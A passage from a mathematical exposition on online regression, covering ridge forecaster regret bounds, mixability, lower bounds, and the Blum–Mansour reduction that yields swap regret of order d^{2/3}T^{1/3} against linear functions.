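Ordinary ridge regression would update $A$ only after making the forecast. Updating it first has the same effect as fitting the past data plus one made-up round with the features $x_t$ and the outcome 0, which is how Gaillard, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2018), in *Uniform regret bounds over R^d for the sequential linear regression problem*, define the method. To see what this does to the forecast, write $A_t$ for the matrix after step 1 of round $t$, write $r_t$ for the ordinary ridge forecast, and let $q_t=x_t^\top A_{t-1}^{-1}x_t$. As *Universal Learning of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) notes, the new forecast is the old one shrunk towards zero:

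$$p_t=\frac{r_t}{1+q_t}.$$

The number $q_t$ measures how unfamiliar the features $x_t$ are. It is close to zero if many earlier rounds had similar features, and large if $x_t$ points in a new direction or is much longer than the earlier feature vectors.

Vovk gives an example where the shrinking matters. A single feature grows enormously each round, and the outcomes alternate between $1$ and $-1$. The latest data point dominates the ordinary ridge fit, so its forecast, cut off at $\pm1$, always equals the previous outcome. It is wrong by 2 every time and loses about $4T$ in total. The modified forecaster shrinks its forecasts close to 0 because each $x_t$ is much larger than the earlier ones. It loses about $T$, as does the best linear rule.

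The forecast $p_t$ does not have to be a linear function of $x_t$, and it is not one, because $A$ already contains $x_t$. If $p_t$ falls outside the range from 0 to 1, the forecaster can announce the nearer endpoint, which is closer to the outcome. This change does not affect later rounds, because $A$ and $b$ do not depend on past forecasts.

### Why the regret is at most about d log T

The proof compares the forecaster with the best penalised fit in hindsight. Let

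$$m_t=\min_u\Big[\sum_{s\le t}(u\cdot x_s-y_s)^2+\lambda\|u\|^2\Big].$$

For any weights $\theta$, the loss of $\theta$ plus the penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ is at least $m_T$. Since $m_0=0$, we can write $m_T$ as the sum of its increases from round to round, and the regret against $\theta$ is at most

$$\lambda\|\theta\|^2+\sum_{t=1}^T\Big[(p_t-y_t)^2-(m_t-m_{t-1})\Big].$$

It remains to find how much $m_t$ increases in one round. The best weights from the earlier rounds predict $r_t$. Changing the weights so that the prediction at $x_t$ moves by $\delta$ makes the fit to the earlier rounds worse by at least $\delta^2/q_t$, and leaves an error of $y_t-r_t-\delta$ on the new round. The best compromise between the two costs $(y_t-r_t)^2/(1+q_t)$, so this is the increase. Now substitute $p_t=r_t/(1+q_t)$ and expand the squares. The terms containing $r_ty_t$ cancel, which leaves

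$$(p_t-y_t)^2-\frac{(y_t-r_t)^2}{1+q_t}=y_t^2\,\frac{q_t}{1+q_t}-q_t\,p_t^2\;\le\;\frac{q_t}{1+q_t}.$$

The modified forecaster shrinks its forecasts to get this cancellation. The same calculation for ordinary ridge regression gives $(r_t-y_t)^2\,q_t/(1+q_t)$. If outcomes and forecasts lie between $-Y$ and $Y$, the factor $(r_t-y_t)^2$ can be as large as $4Y^2$, while the corresponding factor for the modified forecaster is at most $Y^2$. *Competing with Gaussian linear experts* (2009) proves a bound for ordinary ridge regression with this extra factor of 4.

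So a round with unfamiliar features can cost up to 1, and a round with familiar features costs almost nothing. To add up the costs, note that adding $x_tx_t^\top$ to the matrix multiplies its determinant by exactly $1+q_t$. Since $q/(1+q)\le\log(1+q)$, where $\log$ is the natural logarithm,

$$\sum_{t=1}^T\frac{q_t}{1+q_t}\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^T\log(1+q_t)=\log\frac{\det A_T}{\det A_0}=\sum_{k=1}^d\log\Big(1+\frac{g_k}{\lambda}\Big),$$

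where $g_1,\ldots,g_d$ are the eigenvalues of $\sum_t x_tx_t^\top$. These eigenvalues add up to $\sum_t\|x_t\|^2$, which is at most $TR^2$ if every $x_t$ has length at most $R$. Because the logarithm flattens out, the sum of logarithms is largest when all $d$ eigenvalues are equal. If the comparators' weights have length at most $S$, the result is

$$\mathrm{ExtReg}_T\;\le\;\lambda S^2+d\log\Big(1+\frac{TR^2}{d\lambda}\Big).$$

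Choosing $\lambda=1/S^2$ gives $1+d\log(1+TR^2S^2/d)$, the form in which *A Memory Efficient Unified Algorithm for Online Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2026) states the bound. The bound depends on $R$ and $S$ only through their product, because doubling every feature value and halving every weight leaves the forecasts the same. With $RS=1$ the bound is $1+d\log(1+T/d)$. For 10 features and a million rounds this is 116, and allowing weight vectors 100 times as long only raises it to 208.

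When outcomes are 0 or 1 and one feature is always 1, centring the outcomes improves the constant in the bound. The forecaster predicts $y_t-\tfrac12$ instead of $y_t$ and adds $\tfrac12$ to the result. The comparators can account for this shift by changing the weight on the constant feature. In the proof, $y_t^2$ becomes $(y_t-\tfrac12)^2=\tfrac14$, so the leading term of the bound falls to $\tfrac d4\log T$.

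Vovk compares bounds of this kind with earlier guarantees for gradient descent, which needs only about $d$ operations per round. Those guarantees limited the forecaster's loss to twice that of the best linear rule, plus a constant. If the outcomes are noisy, the best rule's loss grows in proportion to $T$, so they allow regret that is linear in $T$.

The ridge forecaster is deterministic, and the proof makes no assumption about how the opponent chooses features and outcomes. The external regret bound therefore holds even against an opponent who can compute every forecast in advance.

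### The case without features

With a single feature that is always 1, the comparators are the constant forecasts. After step 1 of round $t$, the "matrix" $A$ is the number $\lambda+t$, and $b$ counts how often the event has happened, so

$$p_t=\frac{\text{number of past events}}{t+\lambda}.$$

This is almost the running average, which would divide by $t-1$. The centred version with $\lambda=1$ announces

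$$p_t=\frac{\text{number of past events}+1}{t+1},$$

which is Laplace's rule of succession, the classical estimate for the probability that something will happen again. Here $q_t/(1+q_t)=1/(t+1)$, so the regret is at most

$$\frac14+\frac14\sum_{t=1}^T\frac1{t+1}\;\le\;\frac{1+\log(T+1)}4.$$

After a million rounds this is 3.7.

Laplace's rule can also have low external regret but high swap regret, as it does against the earlier opponent who makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below $1/2$. The first forecast is $1/2$, so the day is dry. The second is $1/3$, so it rains. The next three are $2/4$, $2/5$ and $3/6$. Every odd-numbered forecast is $1/2$, so every odd-numbered day is dry. Over a million rounds, the best constant forecast is $1/2$ and the external regret is about 3.3. But replacing the forecast $1/2$ with 0 would have reduced the loss by $1/4$ on each of the 500,000 odd-numbered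 days, so swap regret is at least 125,000. Forecasters with low swap regret can still use the ridge forecaster as a component, but they have to add randomness.

### A second route through mixability

A different argument reaches the same rate by way of finite classes. It needs a property of the loss called mixability, which Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*, define as follows. A loss $\ell$ is *$\beta$-mixable* if for every distribution over forecasts there is a single forecast $p$ such that, for both outcomes $y$,

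$$e^{-\beta\ell(p,y)}\;\ge\;\mathbb E\big[e^{-\beta\ell(P,y)}\big],$$

where $P$ is a forecast drawn from the distribution. In other words, one well-chosen forecast can stand in for a whole mixture of forecasts, whatever happens. Squared loss is 2-mixable. For example, if half of the distribution is on 0 and half on 1, the right-hand side is $(1+e^{-2})/2\approx0.568$ for either outcome, and the forecast $\tfrac12$ achieves $e^{-1/2}\approx0.607$.

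Now take a finite class $\mathcal F$ and give each rule $f$ a share of $1/|\mathcal F|$. After each round, multiply the share of $f$ by $e^{-\beta\ell(f(x_t),y_t)}$, so that rules with large losses lose influence. Let $W_t$ be the sum of the shares after round $t$. At the start of each round the current shares, rescaled to add up to 1, define a distribution over the rules' forecasts, and the forecaster announces the $p_t$ that mixability provides for it. Whatever the outcome, $e^{-\beta\ell(p_t,y_t)}\ge W_t/W_{t-1}$. Multiplying these inequalities over all rounds gives

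$$e^{-\beta\sum_t\ell(p_t,y_t)}\;\ge\;W_T\;\ge\;\frac1{|\mathcal F|}\,e^{-\beta\sum_t\ell(f(x_t),y_t)}$$

for every $f$ in the class. Taking logarithms, the external regret is at most $\frac1\beta\log|\mathcal F|$. For squared loss this is $\frac12\log|\mathcal F|$, which does not grow with $T$ at all. Competing with the best of 1,000 rules costs at most 3.5, whether the game lasts a week or a century.

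The linear class is infinite, so the forecaster competes with a finite *cover* of it instead. This is a set of rules such that every linear rule is within $\varepsilon$ of some member for every possible $x$. Spacing the weight vectors about $\varepsilon/R$ apart achieves this with at most $(1+2RS/\varepsilon)^d$ members. If we cut off all forecasts at 0 and 1, changing a forecast by $\varepsilon$ changes its squared loss by at most $2\varepsilon$. Using the cover therefore costs at most $2\varepsilon T$. With $\varepsilon=1/T$ the cover has about $T^d$ members, and the total regret is at most

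$$2+\frac d2\log(1+2RST).$$

A coarser cover is enough if the best weights in hindsight are strictly inside the allowed range. Near those weights, the total loss grows only with the square of the distance from them, so a cover with $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt T$ adds at most $T\varepsilon^2=1$ to the loss. The leading term is then $\frac d2\log\sqrt T=\frac d4\log T$, the same as for the centred ridge forecaster.

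A literal implementation is infeasible because the cover has about $10^{33}$ members for 10 features, 1,000 rounds and $RS=1$. But Vovk found the ridge forecaster with the same approach, by spreading the initial shares over all weight vectors according to a Gaussian distribution. The sums over rules then become integrals with a closed form, and the calculation needs only the matrix $A$ and the list $b$.

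### The role of curvature

Both routes depend on the fact that squared loss curves upwards as the forecast moves away from the outcome. Consider a loss that is linear in the forecast, such as the absolute error $|q-y|$, and let fair coin flips decide the outcomes. Let $Z$ be the number of heads minus $T/2$, which is typically of order $\sqrt T$. In hindsight, the constant forecast $\tfrac12+\delta$ improves on the forecast $\tfrac12$ by

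$$2\delta Z\ \text{ under absolute error,}\qquad 2\delta Z-T\delta^2\ \text{ under squared loss.}$$

Under absolute error, the comparator's best choice is $\delta=\pm\tfrac12$, which gains $|Z|$, or about $0.4\sqrt T$ on average. No forecaster can anticipate the coin, so every forecaster has an expected regret of at least this much. Under squared loss, the term $T\delta^2$ makes large moves worse. The best choice is $\delta=Z/T$, which gains $Z^2/T$, so the comparator's average gain from chance is only $\tfrac14$ for every $T$. The $\log T$ term arises because the forecaster has to learn the frequency as it goes.

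Absolute error also fails the mixability condition. If a distribution puts half its weight on 0 and half on 1, the best candidate is again $\tfrac12$, but $e^{-\beta/2}$ is smaller than $(1+e^{-\beta})/2$ for every $\beta>0$.

The loss must be curved as a function of the forecast, but not necessarily as a function of the weights. For a given $x_t$, the loss $(\theta\cdot x_t-y_t)^2$ is flat in every direction of $\theta$ that leaves $\theta\cdot x_t$ unchanged. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) points out that a general-purpose analysis, which needs curvature in all directions (strong convexity), would only give regret of order $\sqrt T$ here. The log-determinant argument works because it tracks how much curvature has accumulated in each direction. The resulting regret bound has one logarithmic term for each of the $d$ directions.

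The benefit of curvature also depends on the size of the class. *Online Nonparametric Regression* (Rakhlin and Sridharan, 2014) considers richer classes, for which the logarithm of the size of a cover suited to online play grows like $\varepsilon^{-p}$. For $p$ between 0 and 2, the best possible regret is of order $T^{p/(p+2)}$ up to logarithms, which is below $\sqrt T$. Above $p=2$, the curvature of squared loss no longer improves the rate.

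### No forecaster can do better

The matching lower bound comes from a guessing game with $d$ coins of unknown bias. In each round, the opponent picks a coin at random, tells the forecaster which one, and flips it. The feature vector $x_t$ has a 1 in the position of the chosen coin and zeros elsewhere. A linear rule is then a list of $d$ forecasts, one per coin, and the list of true biases is one of the comparators.

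Announcing $p$ for a coin with bias $\theta$ adds $(p-\theta)^2$ to the expected loss, so the expected regret is at least the sum of the forecaster's squared estimation errors. By round $t$, each coin has come up about $t/d$ times. The bias of a nearly fair coin cannot be estimated from $n$ flips with an average squared error much below $1/(4n)$, which here is $d/(4t)$. Adding up over the rounds gives

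$$\sum_{t=1}^T\frac{d}{4t}\approx\frac d4\log T.$$

To make this rigorous, Gaillard and colleagues draw the biases from a distribution concentrated around one half and apply the van Trees inequality. This is a relative of the Cramér–Rao bound, the standard limit on how precise an unbiased estimate can be, and it also covers biased estimates. The earlier proof by Vovk instead worked out the best possible strategy against the random coins. For outcomes of 0 and 1 and $T\ge8$, Gaillard and colleagues find that the opponent can force a regret of at least

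$$\frac d4\big(\log T-\log\log T-\log d-3\big).$$

This holds even if the forecaster knows from the start which coin will come up in each round. The comparators in the proof have weights between 0 and 1, so it also holds if the class is restricted to weights in that range.

With ten coins and a million rounds, the lower bound is about 15. In the same game, the centred ridge forecaster with $\lambda=1$ applies Laplace's rule to each coin separately, and its regret is at most about 31. Both bounds have the leading term $\frac d4\log T$, so they differ only in lower-order terms.

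### What fails without bounds on weights and features

The upper bound contains $\log(R^2S^2)$, so it is useless unless both the weights and the features are bounded. Gaillard and colleagues show that this dependence is unnecessary if the forecaster knows all the features in advance. They adapt the penalty to the features and obtain a bound of $d\log(1+T/d)+d$ against weights of any length, for outcomes between $-1$ and $1$.

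If the features arrive one at a time, the achievable regret depends on $d$. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Self-Normalized Martingales and Uniform Regret Bounds for Linear Regression* that for $d=1$ some forecaster has regret of order $\log T$ with no bounds on weights or features. For $d\ge2$, an opponent can force regret that grows linearly in $T$.

The outcomes are fair coin flips between $1$ and $-1$, so no forecaster can do better in expectation than to forecast 0 every round and lose $T$ in total. In the notation of the upper bound, the opponent chooses each $x_t$ so that the current ridge fit predicts $r_t=0$ there, which is always possible with two or more features, and makes $x_t$ long enough that $q_t=100$. The penalised loss of the best linear rule then rises by only $(y_t-r_t)^2/(1+q_t)=1/101$ per round. After $T$ rounds the best rule has lost at most $T/101$, so every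 forecaster's expected regret is at least 99% of $T$.

The features must grow exponentially to remain unfamiliar in every round. Bounding only the features does not prevent the opponent's strategy, because the opponent can shrink the whole sequence in advance so that the longest $x_t$ has length 1, and the best linear function then has exponentially large weights. Bounding only the weights also fails, because the features can still grow. If both are bounded, the ridge forecaster's guarantee applies and the strategy no longer works.

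Limits on the opponent's choice of features help only in part. Chen and Yu (2026), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses*, study an opponent who must draw each $x_t$ from a distribution whose density is at most $C$ times that of some fixed distribution. They also use squared loss and outcomes between $-1$ and $1$, and place no limit on the weights. For $d\ge2$ and $C>1$, they show that the opponent can force regret of order $\sqrt{(C-1)dT}$ on every forecaster over long horizons, and that the ridge forecaster with $\lambda=0$ achieves order $\sqrt{CdT}$. The $\sqrt T$ rate is much larger than $d\log T$ but does not contradict it, because the hard cases for $\sqrt T$ need weights larger than any fixed bound.

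## Building a low-swap-regret forecaster from low-external-regret ones

The ridge forecaster cannot guarantee low swap regret because it is deterministic. But a forecaster can run many copies of a similar method and combine their outputs with a little randomness. In 2007, Blum and Mansour showed how to do this for a player choosing among $N$ actions. For forecasts judged against linear functions of $d$ features, a version of their method gives swap regret of order $d^{2/3}T^{1/3}$, up to logarithmic factors.

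### Why the forecaster must randomise

An opponent who can predict every forecast forces swap regret of at least $T/4$ by making it rain exactly when the forecast is below one half. Hu, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses*, state more generally that no deterministic algorithm has sublinear swap regret.

A little randomness stops this opponent. Suppose the forecaster is choosing between 0.49 and 0.51. If the choice is predictable, the opponent makes it rain after every 0.49 and never after 0.51, and swap regret is about $0.26T$. If the forecaster tosses a fair coin instead, the opponent has to choose the weather before the toss, so the share of rainy days is about the same for both forecasts. If that share is one half, each forecast is off by only 0.01, and swap regret is about $0.0001T$. Otherwise, the forecaster can see the actual share from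 past outcomes and move its forecasts.

Announcing the average of 0.49 and 0.51 instead would be enough for external regret but not for swap regret, because the averaged forecast is predictable again.

### Counting rounds by probability

For a forecaster that randomises, the easiest quantity to analyse is *pseudo swap regret*, which weights each possible forecast by its probability instead of counting only the forecast drawn. If the forecaster announces 0.49 or 0.51 with equal probability, half of the round counts towards the 0.49 bucket and half towards the 0.51 bucket.

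Write the grid values as $z_i=i/N$ for $i=0,\ldots,N$, and let $\pi_t(i)$ be the probability of announcing $z_i$ in round $t$. The pseudo swap regret against a class $\mathcal F$ is

$$\mathrm{PSReg}_T(\mathcal F)=\sum_{i=0}^N\;\max_{f_i\in\mathcal F}\;\sum_{t=1}^T\pi_t(i)\Big[\ell(z_i,y_t)-\ell(f_i(x_t),y_t)\Big].$$

Fishelson and colleagues used pseudo swap regret without features, and Luo and colleagues added the features. Pseudo swap regret differs from realised swap regret in when we choose the replacement rules $f_i$. For pseudo swap regret, we fix the rules and then average over the forecaster's draws, whereas for realised swap regret we choose them after seeing the draws. The rules can then also exploit buckets that received an unrepresentative set of rounds by chance.

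### The Blum–Mansour reduction

The reduction runs one copy of a low-external-regret method for each grid value. Copy $i$ is responsible for the rounds on which the forecaster announces $z_i$. If its regret on those rounds is low, no single rule in the class would have done much better there. The difficulty is that the forecast should depend on the copies' recommendations, while the copy responsible depends on the forecast. A suitable choice of probabilities resolves this circularity. Each round has five steps:

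1. Give the features $x_t$ to all $N+1$ copies. Each copy returns a recommendation, which is a probability distribution over the grid.
2. Put the recommendations side by side as the columns of a matrix $Q_t$. The entry $Q_t(j,i)$ is the probability that copy $i$ assigns to the value $z_j$.
3. Find a distribution $\pi_t$ over the grid such that, for every $j$,
$$\pi_t(j)=\sum_{i=0}^N Q_t(j,i)\,\pi_t(i).$$
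4. Draw the forecast from $\pi_t$ and see the outcome $y_t$.
5. Charge copy $i$ the loss of its recommendation multiplied by $\pi_t(i)$, so that the round counts as only a fraction $\pi_t(i)$ of a round for that copy.

The distribution $\pi_t$ in step 3 is a *stationary distribution* of a Markov chain that jumps at random between grid values. From $z_i$, the chain jumps to a value drawn from copy $i$'s recommendation. If its position has distribution $\pi_t$ before a jump, it has the same distribution afterwards. Every finite Markov chain has at least one stationary distribution, and any of them works here.

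This property means the forecaster can either draw $z_j$ directly from $\pi_t$ or use $\pi_t$ to pick a copy and then draw from that copy's recommendation, without changing the probabilities of the announced values. The swap-regret benchmark assigns each round to the announced value, while the copies' guarantees assign it to the copy picked. Under the stationary distribution, the two assignments have the same total loss and the same weights.

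The proof writes this out. Let $R_i$ be the external regret of copy $i$ under its weighted losses:

$$R_i=\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\sum_{t=1}^T\pi_t(i)\Big[\sum_{j=0}^N Q_t(j,i)\,\ell(z_j,y_t)-\ell(f(x_t),y_t)\Big].$$

Add the regrets of all copies. In round $t$, the part that comes from the recommendations is

$$\sum_{i}\sum_j\pi_t(i)\,Q_t(j,i)\,\ell(z_j,y_t)=\sum_j\Big[\sum_i Q_t(j,i)\,\pi_t(i)\Big]\ell(z_j,y_t)=\sum_j\pi_t(j)\,\ell(z_j,y_t),$$

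where the last step uses the stationary distribution. The right-hand side is the forecaster's expected loss. The comparator part of $R_i$ is already the same as the comparator part for bucket $i$ in the definition of pseudo swap regret. Therefore

$$\mathrm{PSReg}_T(\mathcal F)=\sum_{i=0}^N R_i.$$

If each copy guarantees a regret of at most $r$, pseudo swap regret is at most $(N+1)r$. The argument uses no property of the loss and makes no assumption about the opponent. If the copies are deterministic, the only randomness is the draw in step 4, which affects neither the copies nor later values of $\pi_t$, so the bound holds with certainty on every sequence.

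### An example with two values

Let the grid consist of only $1/4$ and $3/4$. Suppose that in some round the copy for $1/4$ recommends $1/4$ with probability 0.7 and $3/4$ with probability 0.3, while the copy for $3/4$ recommends them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The matrix and its stationary distribution are

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.6\\0.3&0.4\end{pmatrix},\qquad \pi=\begin{pmatrix}2/3\\1/3\end{pmatrix}.$$

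To check, the chain moves from $1/4$ to $3/4$ with probability $\tfrac23\times0.3=0.2$, and in the other direction with probability $\tfrac13\times0.6=0.2$. The two flows cancel.

The forecaster therefore announces $1/4$ with probability $2/3$. Suppose it rains. Under squared loss, the forecast $1/4$ costs 0.5625 and the forecast $3/4$ costs 0.0625, and the copies' charges are as follows:

| Copy | Weight | Expected loss of its recommendation | Charge |
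|---|---|---|---|
| for $1/4$ | 2/3 | $0.7\times0.5625+0.3\times0.0625=0.4125$ | 0.275 |
| for $3/4$ | 1/3 | $0.6\times0.5625+0.4\times0.0625=0.3625$ | 0.121 |

The charges add up to 0.396, which equals the forecaster's expected loss, $\tfrac23\times0.5625+\tfrac13\times0.0625$. For the copy responsible for $1/4$, the round counts as two thirds of a rainy day.

If the copy for $1/4$ recommends $1/4$ with certainty, the forecaster can announce $1/4$ every time. But suppose it has rained after most forecasts of $1/4$ and stayed dry after most forecasts of $3/4$, as an opponent would arrange against a deterministic forecaster. Each copy may then recommend the other value with certainty. In that case the forecaster has to randomise, because the only stationary distribution is an even mixture of the two values.

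With only two values available, even this forecaster can have large swap regret. If fair coin flips decide the weather, it rains on about half of the days in either bucket, whatever the forecaster does. Both values are $1/4$ away from this frequency, so swap regret is about $T/16$. Reducing it requires a finer grid and therefore more copies.

### The cost with unrelated actions

Blum and Mansour designed the reduction for a player who chooses among $N$ actions whose losses in each round can be any numbers between 0 and 1. The standard methods for this problem have external regret of order $\sqrt{T\log N}$, according to their textbook chapter on regret. Because the $N$ copies in the reduction share the $T$ rounds, their total regret has a smaller bound than the $N\sqrt{T\log N}$ obtained by adding up their separate bounds.

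Let $G_i=\sum_t\pi_t(i)$ be the total weight that copy $i$ receives. A suitable method has a regret of order $\sqrt{G_i\log N}$ under weighted losses. The weights add up to $T$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

$$\sum_{i=1}^N\sqrt{G_i\log N}\;\le\;\sqrt{N\log N\sum_i G_i}=\sqrt{TN\log N}.$$

Ito (2020) proved a matching lower bound, so no method can improve on this order over long horizons. Moving from external to swap regret therefore multiplies the regret by $\sqrt N$, or the number of rounds needed for a given average regret by $N$. According to *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2023), reaching an average regret of $\varepsilon$ takes about $\log N/\varepsilon^2$ rounds for external regret and $N\log N/\varepsilon^2$ for swap regret with the classical reductions. With 100 actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants, that is about 460 rounds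 for external regret and 46,000 for swap regret.

Dagan and colleagues and Peng and Rubinstein (2023) independently found reductions suited to very large $N$. The number of rounds these need grows only like a power of $\log N$, but exponentially in $1/\varepsilon$. Dagan and colleagues also proved that, even when regret is computed from the probabilities, a player needs either $N/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, or a number exponential in a power of $1/\varepsilon$.

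A forecaster could treat its grid values as unrelated actions, which gives swap regret of order $\sqrt{TN\log N}$ against replacements on the grid. Without features, the best replacement in each bucket is the observed frequency, which lies within $1/(2N)$ of some grid value. Allowing replacements off the grid therefore adds at most $T/(4N^2)$ to swap regret under squared loss. A grid of about $T^{1/5}$ values balances the two terms and gives swap regret of order $T^{3/5}$, up to logarithms. Fishelson and colleagues get the same exponent by applying their general theorem on games with low-dimensional structure.

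This approach treats the grid values as unrelated actions, even though nearby values such as 0.30 and 0.31 always have nearly the same loss. The squared loss is also curved, which reduces external regret from order $\sqrt T$ to order $\log T$ when forecasts can be any number between 0 and 1. To benefit from this, Fishelson and colleagues let each copy choose any number between 0 and 1, then convert it into a distribution over the grid.

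### Rounding at random

The obvious way to convert a number $w$ is to round it to the nearest grid value $z$. Under squared loss this changes the loss by

$$(z-y)^2-(w-y)^2=(z-w)(z+w-2y).$$

The first factor can be as large as $1/(2N)$, and the second does not shrink as the grid becomes finer, so the added loss can be of order $1/N$ per round. For example, rounding 0.34 to 0.3 increases the loss by 0.0544 if it rains and reduces it by 0.0256 if it does not. If the chance of rain were 0.34, the two changes would nearly cancel on average, leaving an increase of $0.04^2=0.0016$. But the opponent can choose rain whenever the forecast is rounded down and no rain whenever it is rounded up.

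Fishelson and colleagues instead round at random to one of the two neighbouring grid values, with probabilities that make the average equal to $w$. For 0.34 on a grid of tenths, this means 0.3 with probability 0.6 and 0.4 with probability 0.4. Let $Z$ be the rounded value. Since $Z-w$ has average zero,

$$\mathbb E\big[(Z-y)^2\big]=(w-y)^2+2(w-y)\,\mathbb E[Z-w]+\mathbb E\big[(Z-w)^2\big]=(w-y)^2+\mathrm{Var}(Z).$$

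The middle term, which would have been of order $1/N$, has disappeared. If $a$ and $b$ are the neighbouring grid values, the variance is $(w-a)(b-w)$. This is largest when $w$ is halfway between them, and so is at most $1/(4N^2)$. In the example, the expected loss increases by $0.04\times0.06=0.0024$ whether it rains or not. The opponent gains nothing from knowing how the forecaster rounds. (Luo and colleagues use the slightly looser bound $1/N^2$, which leads to the same rate.)

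This procedure could have produced the recommendations in the two-value example. On a grid of $1/4$ and $3/4$, it turns 0.4 into the 70–30 mixture and 0.45 into the 60–40 mixture.

Random rounding also keeps the matrix $Q_t$ simple, since each column has at most two nonzero entries. The loss that rounding adds scales with the loss function, so copy $i$'s added loss is also weighted by $\pi_t(i)$. The weights sum to 1 in each round, so rounding adds at most $1/(4N^2)$ per round to the total loss of all the copies.

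### The rate without features

Fishelson and colleagues were the first to combine the pieces into a bound of order $T^{1/3}$ for pseudo swap regret without features, up to logarithms. Their copies use gradient descent, which moves the number $w$ a small step after each round in the direction that would have reduced the loss. For squared loss, their analysis bounds the regret of a copy with total weight $G_i$ by $1+\log(1+G_i)$. Since the logarithm flattens out, the sum of these bounds is largest when all copies have equal weight. Pseudo swap regret is therefore at most

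$$(N+1)\Big[1+\log\Big(1+\frac{T}{N+1}\Big)\Big]+\frac{T}{4N^2}.$$

Over a million rounds, the best $N$ is about 37, which gives a bound of 610. That is far below the 250,000 that an opponent can force on any deterministic forecaster, but far above the 3.7 that was enough for external regret against constants.

### The rate for linear functions

With features, each copy needs low regret against the best linear function on its share of the rounds. Luo and colleagues use Online Newton Step, which keeps a weight vector $\theta$ and forecasts $\theta\cdot x_t$, clipped to $[0,1]$. After each round it updates $\theta$ with a gradient step that is smaller in directions where past gradients have been large. Its regret is of order $d\log T$, like that of the ridge forecaster.

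The method's guarantee has to hold even when the weights $\pi_t(i)$ are very small. Multiplying a loss by a small number reduces its curvature, so a proof that requires a fixed amount of curvature would fail. Online Newton Step instead requires *exp-concavity*, which means that $e^{-\gamma\ell}$ is a concave function of $\theta$ for some fixed $\gamma>0$. Multiplying the loss by a number between 0 and 1 preserves this property for the same $\gamma$. Luo and colleagues verify it for their weighted squared losses with $\gamma=1/50$.

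The ridge forecaster does not fit the reduction as it stands, because it adds the current features to its matrix before forecasting. Here it would have to add them with weight $\pi_t(i)$, which can be computed only after all copies have made their recommendations. Ordinary ridge regression avoids this problem by updating its matrix after the forecast. If it clips its forecasts to $[0,1]$, the earlier proof still works for outcomes of 0 and 1, and the regret of copy $i$ is at most $1+d\log(1+G_iR^2S^2/d)$.

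Now add up the costs. There are about $N$ copies, each with a regret of order $d\log T$, and rounding costs at most $1/N^2$ per round. Ignoring constants,

$$\mathrm{PSReg}_T\;\lesssim\;N\,d\log T+\frac{T}{N^2}.$$

A finer grid increases the first term and reduces the second. They are equal when $N^3=T/(d\log T)$, that is, for

$$N=\Big(\frac{T}{d\log T}\Big)^{1/3}.$$

Each term is then $T^{1/3}(d\log T)^{2/3}$, so pseudo swap regret is of order

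$$d^{2/3}\,T^{1/3}\,(\log T)^{2/3}.$$

This choice of $N$ is optimal up to a constant factor, because a larger $N$ raises the first term above $T^{1/3}(d\log T)^{2/3}$ and a smaller $N$ increases the second term.

The formula for $N$ gives fewer grid intervals when there are more features. Over a million rounds, the number is about 42 for one feature, 19 for ten and 4 for a thousand. Each copy needs more rounds to learn a linear function of more features, so the forecaster has to divide the rounds among fewer copies. The regret bound grows less than proportionally with $d$ because the coarser grid uses fewer copies. Doubling $d$ with $N$ fixed would double the copies' contribution to the bound, but re-optimising the grid limits the increase in the whole bound to a factor of $2^{2/3}$, or about 1.6.

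When each copy runs ordinary ridge regression, with ten features, a million rounds and $RS=1$, a grid with $N=18$ keeps pseudo swap regret below about 2,420, an average of 0.0024 per round. The corresponding bound for external regret is 116.

The procedure is also practical. Updating the 19 copies takes about $19d^2$ arithmetic operations per round, and finding the stationary distribution requires solving a system of 19 linear equations. Choosing $N$ requires knowing the horizon $T$ in advance. If $T$ is unknown, the forecaster can restart with a new grid each time the number of rounds doubles, which increases the bound by only a constant factor.

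### Two changes from the earlier rate

The earlier method of Garg and colleagues has swap regret of order $dT^{3/4}$ against linear functions, up to logarithmic factors. Like the method of Luo and colleagues, it runs one copy per grid value and uses a stationary distribution, but it differs in two steps.

Garg and colleagues round to the nearest grid value and bound the total effect of rounding by $3T/N$. They also use a reduction by Ito that, in each round, picks one copy at random from $\pi_t$, draws the forecast from that copy's recommendation, and gives the round's features and outcome to that copy alone. On average, a copy receives the same losses as in the Blum–Mansour reduction. But the rounds given to a copy are now a random sample, and a comparator chosen in hindsight may look better on that sample than on the weighted rounds. Their bound on this effect is of order $N\sqrt T$, which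 is much larger than the $Nd\log T$ term for the copies' own regret.

They chose sampling because they wanted a reduction that works for any class with a good online regression method. Such a method takes pairs of features and outcomes as input, and it was not clear to them how to give it a fraction of a round. Sampling avoids fractions, and it saves computation because only one copy needs an update per round. For linear functions, however, fractions are easy to handle, since both Online Newton Step and ridge regression accept weighted losses.

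Ignoring $d$ and logarithms, the effect of each change is easy to work out:

| Reduction | Rounding | Bound | Best $N$ | Swap regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled copy per round | nearest value | $T/N+N\sqrt T$ | $T^{1/4}$ | $T^{3/4}$ |
| One sampled copy per round | random | $T/N^2+N\sqrt T$ | $T^{1/6}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Blum–Mansour | nearest value | $T/N+N$ | $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{1/2}$ |
| Blum–Mansour | random | $T/N^2+N$ | $T^{1/3}$ | $T^{1/3}$ |

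Changing the reduction makes the larger difference, but neither change alone reaches $T^{1/3}$. The comparison slightly favours the last row, because Garg and colleagues' bound also covers the forecasts actually drawn, whereas the $T^{1/3}$ bound so far covers only pseudo swap regret.

The difference is large at realistic horizons. With ten features and a million rounds, the older rate, $dT^{3/4}$, is about 316,000. This is weaker than the guarantee for a forecaster that ignores the data and announces one half in every round, whose swap regret is at most $T/4=250{,}000$. The newer rate, $d^{2/3}T^{1/3}$, is about 460, or 2,700 with the factor $(\log T)^{2/3}$ included. To bring the average below 0.01 per round, the older rate requires about $10^{12}$ rounds and the newer one about $10^4$, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

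## Bounding the swap regret of the forecasts actually made

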